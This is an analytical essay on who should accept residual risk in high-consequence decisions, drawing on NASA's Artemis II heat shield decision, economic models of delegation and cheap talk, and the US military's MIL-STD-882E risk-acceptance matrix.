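# Who Should Approve High-Consequence Decisions Under Uncertainty

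## What accepting a risk means, and why people disagree about who should do it

Risk acceptance is the formal decision to go ahead with something dangerous despite the danger that remains after safeguards are in place. Space agencies make this decision before a launch, drug regulators before a medicine goes on sale, government departments before they switch on a computer system, and AI companies before they release a model. Each of them also has to settle who decides. Senior officials have the authority and the wider view, while the people who ran the tests usually know more about what could go wrong. Economists have studied a general form of this problem since the 1940s, and engineers face it whenever a superior has to approve their work.

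### A heat shield with a known flaw

In April 2026, NASA flew four astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II in a capsule whose heat shield had a known flaw. The shield is a layer of Avcoat on the underside of the capsule, and it should char and wear away evenly as the capsule falls through the atmosphere. Pieces of it broke off on the previous flight, Artemis I, which carried no crew in 2022. After a long investigation, NASA traced the damage to trapped gas. The Artemis I capsule had dipped into the atmosphere, skipped back out and then reentered. The heating eased between the dips, so the Avcoat kept producing gas without forming the porous char that lets gas escape, and the pressure cracked it. Ground tests before Artemis I missed the problem because engineers ran them at higher heating rates than the capsule met in flight, and the char forms properly at those rates.

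The Artemis II capsule already had a nearly identical shield attached. Replacing it would have significantly delayed a programme that was already late, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*. NASA kept the shield and changed the flight path to a shorter, gentler skip. Its engineering teams agreed unanimously that they could make an acceptable safety argument for flying this way. In March 2026 managers held the flight readiness review, the last big approval meeting before a launch, and every team polled "go" (Michigan Public, 2026).

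Some well-qualified people thought this was wrong. In *Artemis II’s return to Earth will test Orion’s biggest flaw*, Wattles (2026) interviewed two former astronauts who knew the problem well. Danny Olivas, who had served on the independent review team, called the shield "deviant" and said NASA would not have chosen it, but believed the agency understood it well enough to fly. Charlie Camarda, a heat shield researcher, called the plan "crazy" and had spent months trying to get the leadership to listen. There was no agreed estimate of the risk that could settle the disagreement. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Now Targeting April 1 for Artemis II’s Launch Around The Moon* (2026) reports that the rocket had flown only once and that officials said they had too little data to estimate the chance of losing the crew realistically.

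The crew came home safely, and NASA (2026) later confirmed that the shield had performed as expected. This outcome is weak evidence that the decision was sound, because even if the true chance of disaster had been one in twenty, the crew would still have come home nineteen times out of twenty.

In the Artemis II case, the *residual risk* was the danger that remained after NASA changed the flight path. The *approver* is the person or body entitled to accept that risk, and the *assessor* is the person or team that gathers and interprets the evidence about it. The investigators were the assessors and NASA's leaders were the approvers. Jared Isaacman, the agency's Administrator, was open about how much he relied on other people's work. In an interview quoted in Live Science's *There's an issue with the Artemis II heat shield*, he said he had no doubt that the team had done the right analysis,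 and also that the shield "has to work". The *decision level* is how high in an organisation, or how far outside it, the approver sits. *Delegation* gives the decision to someone lower down, usually nearer the evidence, and *escalation* passes it up. An *override* is an approver's decision against the assessor's recommendation.

People also accept risks without saying so. Under NASA's internal rules, *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), a manager who waives a requirement and thereby affects safety has accepted a risk, however the waiver is labeled. The same can be true of a manager who cancels a test that the project had promised. Anyone judging whether approvals are well assigned should look for these decisions first. NASA made several of them about the Artemis II heat shield before the flight came up for approval. In 2015 it chose large Avcoat blocks over the older honeycomb,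 which had manufacturing faults of its own and was slow to make. Technicians then fitted the second shield before the first had flown. By the time anyone met to approve the flight, the alternatives had become very expensive.

### The case for a senior approver

A risk can look small to every team that holds a piece of it and still be large for the organisation. If twenty teams each accept an independent 1-in-200 chance of losing the vehicle, together they have accepted a chance of almost one in ten. Someone who can see all twenty risks has to calculate that total. For this reason, NASA wants some decisions to take account of the total probability of losing a crew. It also advises that the level above the one where a risk first appears is generally best placed to tell whether the risk affects other work.

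Computer security has the same problem, because a weakness in one system can expose others that depend on it. *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a senior official the approver. This official reads the assessors' findings, then consults whoever oversees risk for the whole organisation. The person overseeing risk can supply facts that a test of one system would not produce, such as which other systems depend on it, how badly the organisation needs it and how much risk the organisation has decided to tolerate.

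Senior people also control budgets and schedules. An engineer who is asked whether the existing shield is safe enough can say yes or no, but cannot order a new shield or delay the Moon flight. Pam Melroy, who oversaw the heat shield investigation as NASA's deputy administrator, told Wattles that programme managers sometimes have to trade cost, schedule and performance against each other. Someone with no power over cost or schedule can only compare the proposed flight with no flight. Replacing the shield or delaying the flight may be the best option, though NASA pointed out that changing how it made the Avcoat blocks would bring uncertainties of its own. Under NASA's rules, a unit passes a decision up when it lacks the resources or authority to manage the risk. The rules also justify accepting a safety risk partly by a finding that people have done everything practical to reduce it, and what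 counts as practical depends a good deal on who controls the budget.

Accountability is one reason to have a single person accept a risk. That person has a strong reason to ask awkward questions before signing, and everyone else knows whom to hold responsible afterwards. NASA assigns each risk acceptance to one responsible individual and expressly rules out a committee. NIST goes further and forbids the approver to delegate the acceptance to any other official.

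Legitimacy matters most when the harm would fall on outsiders. A heat shield engineer may know better than anyone how likely a capsule is to break up, but that knowledge doesn't give the engineer the right to decide what danger people on the ground should accept. At NASA, only the Administrator may consent to a risk to life or property on behalf of the general public, and the Administrator answers to an elected government.

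The strongest argument for senior approval is that an organisation can brief a person with authority about a danger, but cannot give an engineer the standing to choose on behalf of strangers or the budget to pay for the safer choice. On this view, senior people do not need to understand the danger best, as long as they are well briefed.

### The case for deciding near the evidence

The other side doubts that a briefing can convey everything the decision-maker needs to know. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), an attack on central economic planning, is the classic text for this view. Friedrich Hayek distinguished scientific rules from knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper knows which cargo vessels are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows that one machine is standing idle. Such facts are valuable but short-lived, and they are lost in statistics,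 because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for the decision. Hayek concluded that planners must find some way to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

Risk reports often group very different dangers together. NASA's units, for example, may report upward with a risk matrix, a grid that sorts dangers by likelihood and severity. Engineers can put two dangers in the same square even when one is a familiar fault with a long record and the other is a guess about something nobody has tested.

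Hayek allowed that for scientific knowledge a body of well-chosen experts might be in the best position, though someone would still have to choose them. He also wrote that the man on the spot cannot decide from local knowledge alone, and needs enough information about the wider world to fit his decision into it. In a market, he gets that information from prices. If tin grows scarce, its price rises, and users economise without having to learn why. An engineer on a launch team has no market price to show how much delay a slightly safer re-entry is worth, so half of Hayek's solution is missing inside an organisation that accepts risks.

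Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (1992) looks inside organisations and sorts knowledge by how hard it is to transfer. *Specific knowledge* is hard to transfer and *general knowledge* is easy, with a continuous range in between. Knowledge counts as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, so buying a physics book does not transfer physics. By this definition much scientific knowledge is also specific, which narrows Hayek's exception for experts. A senior official can receive the whole heat shield report and still be unable to tell a sound argument in it from a weak one.

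They also argued that information often looks easier to transfer in hindsight than it was at the time, a point that applies with some force to accidents. Afterward, a short message such as "The ground tests ran too hot" may seem enough to have prevented the accident. But to send it in advance, somebody must already know that this fact, among thousands about the tests, is the one that matters. Otherwise the only way to get it across is to send all the material, most of which the recipient will never use, so the effort of transferring that one fact is really the effort of transferring everything.

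An organisation can then either move the knowledge to the person with the right to decide, or move the right to decide to the person with the knowledge. Jensen and Meckling thought that designers of information systems had worked hard on the first remedy and that economists and managers had rather neglected the second.

Moving the right has its own cost, because the people lower down have aims of their own. Jensen and Meckling drew the trade-off as two curves. Let *d* be the number of levels between the chief executive and whoever decides. The cost of poor information, *I*(*d*), falls as the decision moves down towards the people who know. The cost of conflicting aims, *A*(*d*), rises, and rises faster the further down it goes. The best level is the one where the total is lowest, which is where one more step down would save as much on information as it loses on conflicting aims:

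*I*′(*d*) + *A*′(*d*) = 0

Even there the organisation goes on making some bad decisions of both kinds. (Later economists turned this picture into formal models of delegation.)

The picture gives the senior side some support. *I*(*d*) is lowest at the level where the knowledge is, and the curve is flat there, while *A*(*d*) is still rising. Moving the decision up slightly from that level therefore loses almost no information and reduces the conflict of aims. Even in a theory built to explain why firms delegate, the right place for a decision is somewhat above the person who knows most. Jensen and Meckling also noted that specific knowledge exists at every level. The chief executive may have the best knowledge of the strategic position, just as a machine operator knows the quirks of one machine.

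But the curve for conflicting aims starts from zero at the top because the theory takes the chief executive's aims as the standard and counts everyone else's departure from them as a loss. That is reasonable for a firm deciding what to stock, but much less so for a launch, where the people at the top may be under the most pressure to keep a date. If the standard is the interest of the crew, the conflict of aims may be worst at the top, and the argument for moving the decision back up disappears. The best reply that advocates of delegation have is that the senior official knows less about the danger and may also want the flight more.

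### Four questions inside one

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "who should decide?" as one question when it contains at least four. Who knows the facts? Who has the right to say how much danger a given benefit is worth? Who has a *stake*, an interest of their own in one answer, which makes them weigh gains and losses differently from the people in danger? Who is exposed to the harm?

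For Artemis II, different people had the knowledge, the right to decide, a stake in the schedule and exposure to the danger. The investigators knew most about Avcoat, the heat shield material. The Administrator had the right to weigh the values, since NASA's rules let the Administrator set how much risk the agency will take in human space flight. The programme's managers had a stake in the schedule, and so did Lockheed Martin, the contractor that built the shield and publicly supported flying it. The four astronauts in the capsule were exposed to the danger. Assessors can have stakes too. An engineer who has spent two years explaining a fault may be readier than an outsider to believe that the explanation is complete.

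On paper, NASA's rules give several of these people separate roles. The manager accepts the risk. Specialists called technical authorities, who cover safety, engineering and health, must agree that the technical case is sound, and if they refuse, the decision goes up a level. When people will be in danger, their official spokesperson and their supervisors must formally consent for them. KWBU (2026) reported that the Artemis II crew also joined the readiness review remotely. NIST similarly separates the assessor from the approver. It has the approver consider harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation, but the roles it lists for the decision all belong to officials or people who run the system.

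The questions remain connected even when different people answer them. The mission's commander, Reid Wiseman, said the shield would be safe on the new flight path because the investigators had found the root cause. Consent based on an assessment is only as sound as that assessment. The engineers who serve as technical authorities also make value judgements, because NASA asks them to concur that the risk is acceptable, which includes agreeing that the manager has properly balanced safety and mission success against cost and schedule.

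The argument about the shield contains the same mixture. When NASA's teams agreed that they could make an "acceptable" case for flying, they answered both a question about gas and heat and a question about how much safety is enough. Their unanimous finding that the old shield could fly safely did not establish that flying it was better than waiting for a new one, though many listeners may have heard it that way. Camarda and Olivas disagreed partly about how well NASA understood the fault, and further tests might have resolved that disagreement. Camarda also complained to Wattles that the agency could have fixed the problem long before and kept putting it off, an objection that no test of Avcoat could settle.

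Those who favour a senior approver usually base their case on who has the right to weigh values, and assume that somebody can give the approver the facts in usable form. The case for delegation rests on who knows the facts, and assumes that the organisation has settled its values clearly enough for junior staff to apply them. Either assumption can be wrong. Many organisations compromise by sending only the larger risks to senior approvers, which helps only if junior staff can tell which risks are large.

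## Estimating how much the approver will not know

Even when junior staff can tell which risks are large, that information has to reach the approver. Suppose a test engineer finds that a battery overheated in three of twenty test runs, each time after fast charging. The engineer's supervisor reports that the battery is safe in normal use. The head of department reports that it meets the requirement, and the approver sees a green square on a chart. Each summary is a fair reading of the one before it, but the approver cannot tell from the green square that the battery overheated in three runs, or that the supervisor's "normal use" excluded fast charging.

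In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) used the term *uncertainty absorption* for what happens when people draw a conclusion from a body of evidence and pass it on without the evidence. Organisations cannot do without this, because an approver who read every test record would have no time for anything else. But the person who receives the conclusion can no longer judge how well the evidence supported it. At the readiness review for Artemis II, every team polled "go", and nobody could tell from that answer alone how close a team had come to "no go".

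Absorption also shifts power towards whoever draws the conclusion. Deimen and Szalay model two divisions, one of which gathers evidence and advises the other. The adviser honestly reports its inferences but not the underlying observations, and the other division takes the advice at face value. The outcome is the same as if the adviser had held the authority.

Losses compound with each level. If each of four levels passes on a warning with probability 0.8, only 41% of warnings reach the approver (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). No single manager in that chain looks negligent, yet most warnings are lost, as engineers' warnings were before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. The 41% figure assumes that the levels fail independently. If every level tends to drop the same poorly written warnings, the first level removes most of them and later levels lose fewer of the rest, so up to 80% can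 reach the approver.

### A release decision in numbers

Suppose an organisation has to decide whether to release a system, and one such system in ten is unsafe. Releasing a safe one gains 5 units, releasing an unsafe one loses 100, and holding back gives 0. Without a test, releasing would average 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5 units, so the organisation should hold back.

Now an assessor tests each system, and the test flags 90% of the unsafe ones and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are unsafe, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 90 safe systems, so a flagged system has an even chance of being unsafe. Of the 820 unflagged systems, only 10 are unsafe. An assessor who has the right to decide and weighs the loss fully releases those 820 and holds back the rest. That gains 810 × 5 and loses 10 × 100, an average of +3.05 for each system tested.

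Suppose instead that a senior approver decides, weighs the loss just as fully, and releases any system that arrives without a flag. Only a share *s* of the flags reach her. Each flag that gets through stops a release that would have lost 47.5 on average, and 18% of systems have flags, so perfect transmission is worth 0.18 × 47.5 = 8.55. Her average result is

−5.5 + 8.55*s*

At *s* = 0.7 this is +0.49. It reaches zero at *s* = 0.64, the share left after two levels each pass on 80% of what they receive.

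| Who decides | Average result |
|---|---|
| Assessor who weighs the loss fully | +3.05 |
| Approver who receives 80% of flags (one level) | +1.34 |
| Approver who receives 70% of flags | +0.49 |
| Anyone who holds back every system | 0 |
| Approver who receives 64% of flags (two levels) | −0.03 |
| Approver who receives 41% of flags (four levels) | −2.00 |
| Anyone who releases despite a flag | −5.50 |

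An approver who knew that she was getting only 41% of the flags would refuse everything and score 0. The damage comes from treating the absence of a flag as clearance. When every flag arrives, an unflagged system has a 1.2% chance of being unsafe. When only 41% arrive, the chance is 6.8%, which is above the 4.8% at which release stops being worthwhile. The file looks the same in both cases, so she cannot tell which case she is in by reading it more carefully.

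The assessor's result depends on the decider giving the loss enough weight. After a flag, the decider compares an even chance of gaining 5 with an even chance of losing 100. Someone who counts less than one twentieth of that loss will release anyway, and the average falls to −5.5, the same as without the test. A manager whose bonus depends on the release date, and who would bear almost none of the harm, could easily be in this position. But a decider who counts a tenth of the loss makes the same choices as one who counts all of it, so in a yes-or-no decision a personal stake may do no harm until it is large enough to change the answer.

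The two dangers can be compared directly. Let *q* be the chance that the assessor, given the decision, would be someone who releases despite a flag. Delegation then averages 3.05 − 8.55*q*. This beats the senior approver whenever *q* is smaller than 1 − *s*, the share of flags that go missing on the way up. If 30% of flags go missing, the organisation should delegate unless it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the assessor would ignore them. (Once *s* falls below 0.64, the approver's better option is to refuse everything, and delegation beats that as long as *q* is below 0.36.)

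That comparison assumes that an assessor with a bad stake still reports flags honestly when someone else decides. If the assessor would hide them instead, a senior approver who relies on the flags never does better than delegation, because she receives none in the cases where she was supposed to help. She can protect herself only by refusing everything. An approver above a possibly compromised assessor therefore needs flags that the assessor cannot suppress, for example from a second, independent reviewer.

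### Why an adviser with a stake becomes vague

Advisers can also slant what they say without hiding anything outright. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows the truth and a decision-maker who does not, when their interests differ somewhat. The adviser can send any message without direct penalty, and nobody can check it, which economists call *cheap talk*. In equilibrium, the adviser in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The ranges can be finer when the two sides' interests are closer.

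The standard version is the *uniform-quadratic* case. Let *θ* be the amount of precaution that a danger warrants, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The approver wants to take exactly *θ*. The assessor is more cautious and wants *θ* + *b*, where *b* is the assessor's bias. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the precaution they wanted and the precaution taken.

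If *b* = 0.1, an assessor who finds a danger of 0.4 wants precaution of 0.5, and would report 0.5 if the approver took reports literally. The approver expects this and subtracts 0.1, so the assessor adds more, and exact reports stop being informative. The assessor can still convey something by saying only "low" or "high", and the approver then responds with the middle of the range that each word covers. The cutoff between the ranges has to be the danger at which the assessor has no preference between the two words. Here that is 0.3, because "low" then leads to precaution of 0.15 and "high" to 0.65, and an assessor who finds exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between them.

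The word "high" covers a range more than twice as wide as "low" does, so the approver learns less from a cautious assessor's alarms than from their reassurances. If the assessor wants less precaution than the approver, as someone hoping to launch might, the pattern reverses and the approver learns less from the reassurances.

Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, set out the general formulas. The assessor can use *N* different messages only if *b* is below 1/(2*N*(*N* − 1)), and the approver's average cost is then

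1/(12*N*²) + (*N*² − 1)*b*²/3

With *b* = 0.1, at most two messages can work, and the lowest loss possible with advice is 1/48 + 0.01 = 0.031. There is always another equilibrium in which the approver ignores the assessor and the assessor, expecting this, says nothing useful.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares asking for advice with handing over the decision. An assessor who decides takes precaution of *θ* + *b* every time, so the approver's loss is *b*². At *b* = 0.1 the loss is 0.010, a third of the loss from asking for advice.

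| Bias *b* | Messages that work | Cost of asking for advice | Cost of delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.090 |

In this model, delegation is better than advice whenever advice conveys any information. An approver who keeps the decision avoids a small, constant distortion but makes large errors, because she has to treat every danger above 0.3 alike. Above *b* = 0.25, the assessor's advice is useless to her, but delegation is still better until *b* reaches 0.289. Beyond that point, the loss from delegating, *b*², exceeds 1/12, the loss from choosing the midpoint without information, so the uninformed approver should decide alone.

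The 0.289 applies to delegation without limits. Jain and Roy point out that a cap on discretion handles small conflicts well, and it helps with larger ones too. At *b* = 0.3, letting the assessor choose any precaution up to 0.7 gives the approver a loss of 0.054, compared with 0.083 from deciding blindly. Dessein found that giving the decision to an intermediary is sometimes best. He also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the superior worse off unless the conflict is extreme, which is a problem for organisations that treat a senior signature as an extra safeguard with no downside.

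Much of this changes when the answer can only be yes or no. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, studied a biased expert who recommends accepting or rejecting a project. If the recommendation is informative, an uninformed superior follows it, so the result is the same as delegation. If the expert is so biased that the recommendation is uninformative, the superior rejects the project, which is better than delegating. If she has some information of her own, asking for advice is better than delegating. According to *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), a small disagreement is not worth an override when there are few options, but on a continuous scale any disagreement makes the superior want to adjust the answer, and the adviser anticipates this.

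The release example is a yes-or-no decision, so the senior approver's only disadvantage is that some flags never reach her. Real approvals often look like yes-or-no decisions but also involve a choice of degree. NASA's heat shield decision included how far to change the flight path, and a release can go to a hundred users or a million. Dessein's case for delegating is stronger when the main question is how much to do.

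### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. A superior can have formal authority without real authority. If she has learned nothing about the options herself and her subordinate's interests are not too far from hers, she keeps the right to overrule him but has no grounds for doing so. Her best course is to approve whatever he recommends, since she might pick something worse on her own.

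Overload is one common reason an approver knows too little. A superior with many subordinates learns less about each proposal, so she approves more of them on the subordinate's word. Urgency is another reason. In one model, where a superior can investigate only once a proposal arrives, she investigates less thoroughly when the project will be useful for a shorter time, and not at all if she trusts the subordinate enough. An approver who gets the file the night before a launch may have very little real authority, however senior she is.

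The obvious remedy is for the approver to investigate more, but this has a cost. In the model, the subordinate puts in effort to learn about the options, and succeeds with probability *e*. The superior makes her own enquiries and succeeds with probability *E*, in which case she picks the option she prefers. The subordinate gains a benefit *B* from getting his own choice, which happens only if the superior has learned nothing. He therefore works up to the point where

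(1 − *E*) × *B* = the cost of a little more effort

If the superior's chance of finding out for herself rises from zero to a half, the reward for the subordinate's extra effort halves. He works less because his work is less likely to make a difference. An engineer who expects the leadership to overrule any call for delay has the same reason not to spend another month looking for faults. Delegation removes the fear of being overruled, and in the model it always increases the subordinate's effort. But the superior loses control and makes fewer enquiries of her own.

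Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should overload its managers somewhat, because subordinates can trust a busy boss not to interfere. That is poor advice for someone approving dangerous activities. In their model, a superior who approves a proposal without scrutiny risks only a smaller profit than she could have had, but someone who approves a dangerous activity risks much worse.

They limit the result to work where nobody knows in advance what the right answer looks like and the subordinate has to find it. Where both sides already know what counts as misconduct, as with tax evasion or embezzlement, closer checking makes people behave better. Risk assessment includes both kinds of work. Checking that the assessors ran every required test will probably lead to more testing, but an approver who regularly substitutes her own judgement about which unfamiliar hazards matter may get fewer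 hazards reported.

The same fear affects what people say early on. A subordinate can help the superior investigate by telling her what he already knows, for example that only a few of the options deserve attention. In the model, he does so only if he would gain more from her being well informed than from making the decision himself. Her formal authority can encourage him to talk if they trust each other. If their aims differ sharply, he keeps quiet, and an independent subordinate would tell her more.

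### Evidence that the approver can check

Crawford and Sobel's adviser becomes vague because nobody can verify what he says. Evidence such as a test record, a failed part or a reproducible fault can change this, but only if it supports the direction he favours. In *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, Sobel (2007) considers an adviser who wants a higher action than the decision-maker does. If the adviser can always prove that the truth is *at least* as high as it is, the decision-maker learns the truth. An adviser with the highest finding shows his proof, as does one with the next highest, and so on down, until the decision-maker can read silence as a sign that there was little to show. If the adviser can prove only that the truth is *no higher* than it is, the ability creates no new equilibria, because he seldom wants to use it.

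A cautious assessor can prove that the danger exceeds a given level with one bad test result. An assessor who wants to go ahead has to prove that the danger is below a given level, which is much harder because a hundred clean runs do not rule out a failure on the next one. Checkable evidence therefore works best when the assessor is more worried than the approver. When the assessor is keen to proceed, the approver has to ask for the failed tests, because the assessor gains nothing by volunteering them.

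Audits help even if nobody is hiding anything. The approver described earlier, who receives 41% of flags, averages −2.00. If her staff check the original test records for half of the systems that arrive without a flag, and find every missing flag among them, she sees 70% of flags and her average rises to +0.53. Whether that is worth doing depends on the cost of an audit, but she keeps the decision and the assessor does not have to persuade four levels of management.

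### Catastrophic losses and unknown odds

The size of the loss matters as much as the quality of the messages. If the loss from an unsafe release rises from 100 to 200, the share of flags the approver needs to receive for releasing to be better than holding back rises from 64% to 88%. At a loss of 405, even an assessor who sees every flag only breaks even, because the test misses one unsafe system in ten and those misses cancel all the gains. Above that loss, nobody should release a system based on this test, and moving the decision up or down the hierarchy makes no difference until someone builds a better test.

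A decider's stake in the outcome is also more dangerous when the possible loss is very large. A manager can lose a job only once, and a company can lose no more than it owns, however much the public is harmed. As the total loss grows, the decider bears a smaller share of it, and that share is more likely to fall below the level needed for a flag to change the decision.

A possible catastrophe, however, gives a poorly informed approver a use for her formal authority. Aghion and Tirole mention a variant of their model in which one of the projects would be a real loss for the superior. If the subordinate can supply proof, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled that project out. She still doesn't know which of the remaining options is best, but she no longer simply defers to him on the question that matters most. This works for an approver who is willing to say no by default and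 has time to wait for the proof.

An assessor may also be unsure of the odds. In the release example, uncertainty about how good the test is matters far more than uncertainty about how common unsafe systems are. Following the flags is the right policy whether unsafe systems make up 1% or 30% of the total. But if the test catches 50% of unsafe systems instead of 90%, releasing every unflagged system averages −0.95, and the organisation would do better not to release them. The test has to catch about 60% to break even. For a new kind of hazard, nobody may know whether it does, and the assessor who designed the test is not the best person to judge.

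An uncertain assessor also weakens the theoretical case for delegating. *Confidence and Organizations* (2026) models delegation with two possible states and an imperfect signal. Even when the agent's beliefs are those that suit the principal best, delegating is worthwhile in this model only if the square of the average conflict is no greater than the variance in the truth that the agent's signal explains. By the same logic, in the uniform-quadratic case, an assessor whose evidence explains half the variance should get the decision only if *b* is below about 0.20, compared with 0.289 for a fully informed assessor.

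A superior's ignorance has the opposite effect. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a superior who has no idea how likely each state of the world is and wants to limit her worst possible loss. The best fixed rule is to delegate completely if the subordinate's bias is at most 0.5, and otherwise not at all. A rule with a safe default, a hurdle for departing from it and randomly varying limits on discretion does better. But the improvement depends on the randomness, which a safety organisation would probably struggle to justify to the public.

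An organisation can do all this without trusting its assessors with everything. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that delegating every possible decision is safe only under *total trust*, which means that whenever the superior learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least a certain size, she comes to expect the same. Few people deserve that much trust on every subject. Trusting an assessor about a particular kind of test, based on a record of past results, requires much less.

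### What an organisation can measure

The most useful number is an estimate of *s*. An organisation can get one by taking the concerns that engineers logged about past decisions and counting how many reached the approver before she signed. A concern should count only if it reached her in a form she could have acted on, so a line in an appendix that reports "failed three times in twenty" as "meets the requirement" does not count. Tracing each concern level by level also shows where concerns are lost. One manager who passes on 40% of them is a different problem from four in succession who each pass on 80%, even though about the same share reaches the approver in both cases.

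A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If 32 of 50 concerns arrived, the estimate is 64%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 51% to 77%. In the release example, that range runs from an average loss of 1.1 to an average gain of 1.1. Serious concerns are worth counting separately, because a high overall rate could come mostly from trivial ones.

The log will also miss whatever people decided not to write down. Confidential interviews with the people who ran the tests can give some idea of how much was left out. Aghion and Tirole raise the same difficulty about measuring real authority. Counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates can mislead, because subordinates don't make proposals they know will fail. An approver who has never overridden anyone may be rubber-stamping, or her staff may have learned to propose only what she will approve. Aghion and Tirole suggest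 also using questionnaires, looking at who benefits from the decisions, and finding out whom people in the organisation lobby for approval.

Some simpler records help to separate those explanations. The time between the approver receiving the full file and signing it limits how much she can have checked. The number of approvals she handles in a month measures overload. A record of how often she asked for original test data, and whether any answer ever changed her decision, is also useful. The equivalent check for the assessors is to run their test on systems already known to be unsafe and count how many it catches.

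## Setting the approval level by the size of the risk

Many organisations set a rule in advance that the larger the risk, the more senior the person who must accept it. The US military has one of the most explicit versions. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers call MIL-STD-882E, sets out how to rate the danger from an aircraft, weapon or other system, and a separate instruction names the official who must accept risks at each rating. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 of September 2023 as the current edition. The standard may not last in this form, since slides from a 2024 briefing at NDIA, a defence industry association, list cancelling it among a working group's options.

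### From a hazard to a signature

Engineers first rate how bad an accident could be. A *catastrophic* accident could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, cause serious and irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. A *critical* accident could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost from $1 million up to $10 million. Injuries that make someone miss a day of work are *marginal*, and anything less severe is *negligible*.

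Engineers then rate how likely the accident is, on a scale from *frequent* to *improbable*. Under the standard, they should preferably use data on actual failure rates. If there are none, they choose a level by its verbal description. For example, a *remote* accident is one that is "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item". An appendix gives numerical ranges, but only as guidance.

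The two ratings together give the risk level:

| Probability (suggested range) | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
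| Improbable (below 1 in 1 million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the programme manager, who runs the project, accepts low and medium risks. Serious risks go to a programme executive officer, who normally oversees a group of related programmes. High risks go to the component acquisition executive, the top procurement official of a military service. An official at the required level must sign before the system exposes anyone to the hazard. According to slides from a 2012 NDIA briefing, this requirement dates from March 2007.

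For serious and high risks, a representative of the users must also formally agree. When the danger arises in a test, this representative comes from the command responsible for the people exposed. The representative must be at the same level as the approver, so that the approver cannot outrank the person who speaks for those in danger.

The rule lets everyone know before an argument starts who will have to sign, and senior officials see only the risks that most need their attention and budgets. But its top severity category is too broad for some purposes. An accident that kills one mechanic and one that kills everyone aboard a full transport aircraft are both catastrophic, so at the same probability the same official accepts either. An organisation whose activities could kill thousands of people would need further categories at the top.

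Local rules can also lower the approval level. At one test centre, a U.S. Air Force supplement relabels the standard's medium risks as low and lets a squadron commander or director approve them. In the standard's table, medium risks include hazards that could kill someone but probably never will.

### One in a thousand

Suppose a valve in a new vehicle could stick and start a fatal fire. If the engineers put the chance at 1 in 900 over the vehicle's life, the hazard counts as catastrophic and occasional, so the risk is high and the acquisition executive decides. If they put it at 1 in 1,100, the hazard counts as remote instead of occasional, so the risk is serious and the programme executive officer decides. The first estimate is only about 22% higher than the second. Yet a hazard at 1 in 1,100 goes to the same official as one at 1 in 900,000, which is about 800 times less likely.

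Engineers can seldom measure a probability precisely enough to know which side of an approval threshold it falls on. If 1,000 vehicles have completed their service lives without a fire, the chance of a fire per vehicle could still be as high as about 1 in 330, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 vehicles without a fire. When a risk is close to the threshold, the assessor therefore effectively decides who approves it by judging which side it falls on.

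The line at one in a million matters more because two protections end there. Below it, a potentially fatal hazard is only a medium risk, so the programme manager can accept it and the users' representative no longer has to agree. The programme manager, who answers for cost and schedule, also supervises the engineer whose hazard estimate determines whether anyone else needs to consent. This can bias the estimate even if nobody lies, because an engineer who honestly can't choose between "remote" and "improbable" knows that "improbable" will cause less trouble.

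The choice of unit can shift the rating too. The appendix lets a programme count accidents per flight hour, per missile firing, per year of service or over the life of one item. For example, engineers might expect a fatal fault once in 200,000 flight hours on aircraft that each fly for 10,000 hours. The fault is remote when counted per flight hour, and the risk is serious. Over the life of one aircraft, the chance is 1 in 20, which makes the fault probable and the risk high. Programmes must write down the numerical definitions they use, so an outsider who checks them could notice the difference.

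Having someone outside the programme check the estimates that fall near a line, along with a random sample of the rest, would be a better protection than moving the lines, which would only create the same problem elsewhere. The Pentagon already does something similar for some programmes. Before major milestones, it sends in technical experts who, it says, should be independent of both the programme office and the chain of command above it. Those teams review technical risk in general, but a smaller team could do the same for individual hazards.

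### When nobody knows the odds

A risk matrix assigns the same approver whether a probability is guessed or well measured. If an engineer guesses that a fatal hazard has a 1 in 1,200 chance of occurring, the decision goes to the programme executive officer. Should a more senior official decide when the probability is only a guess?

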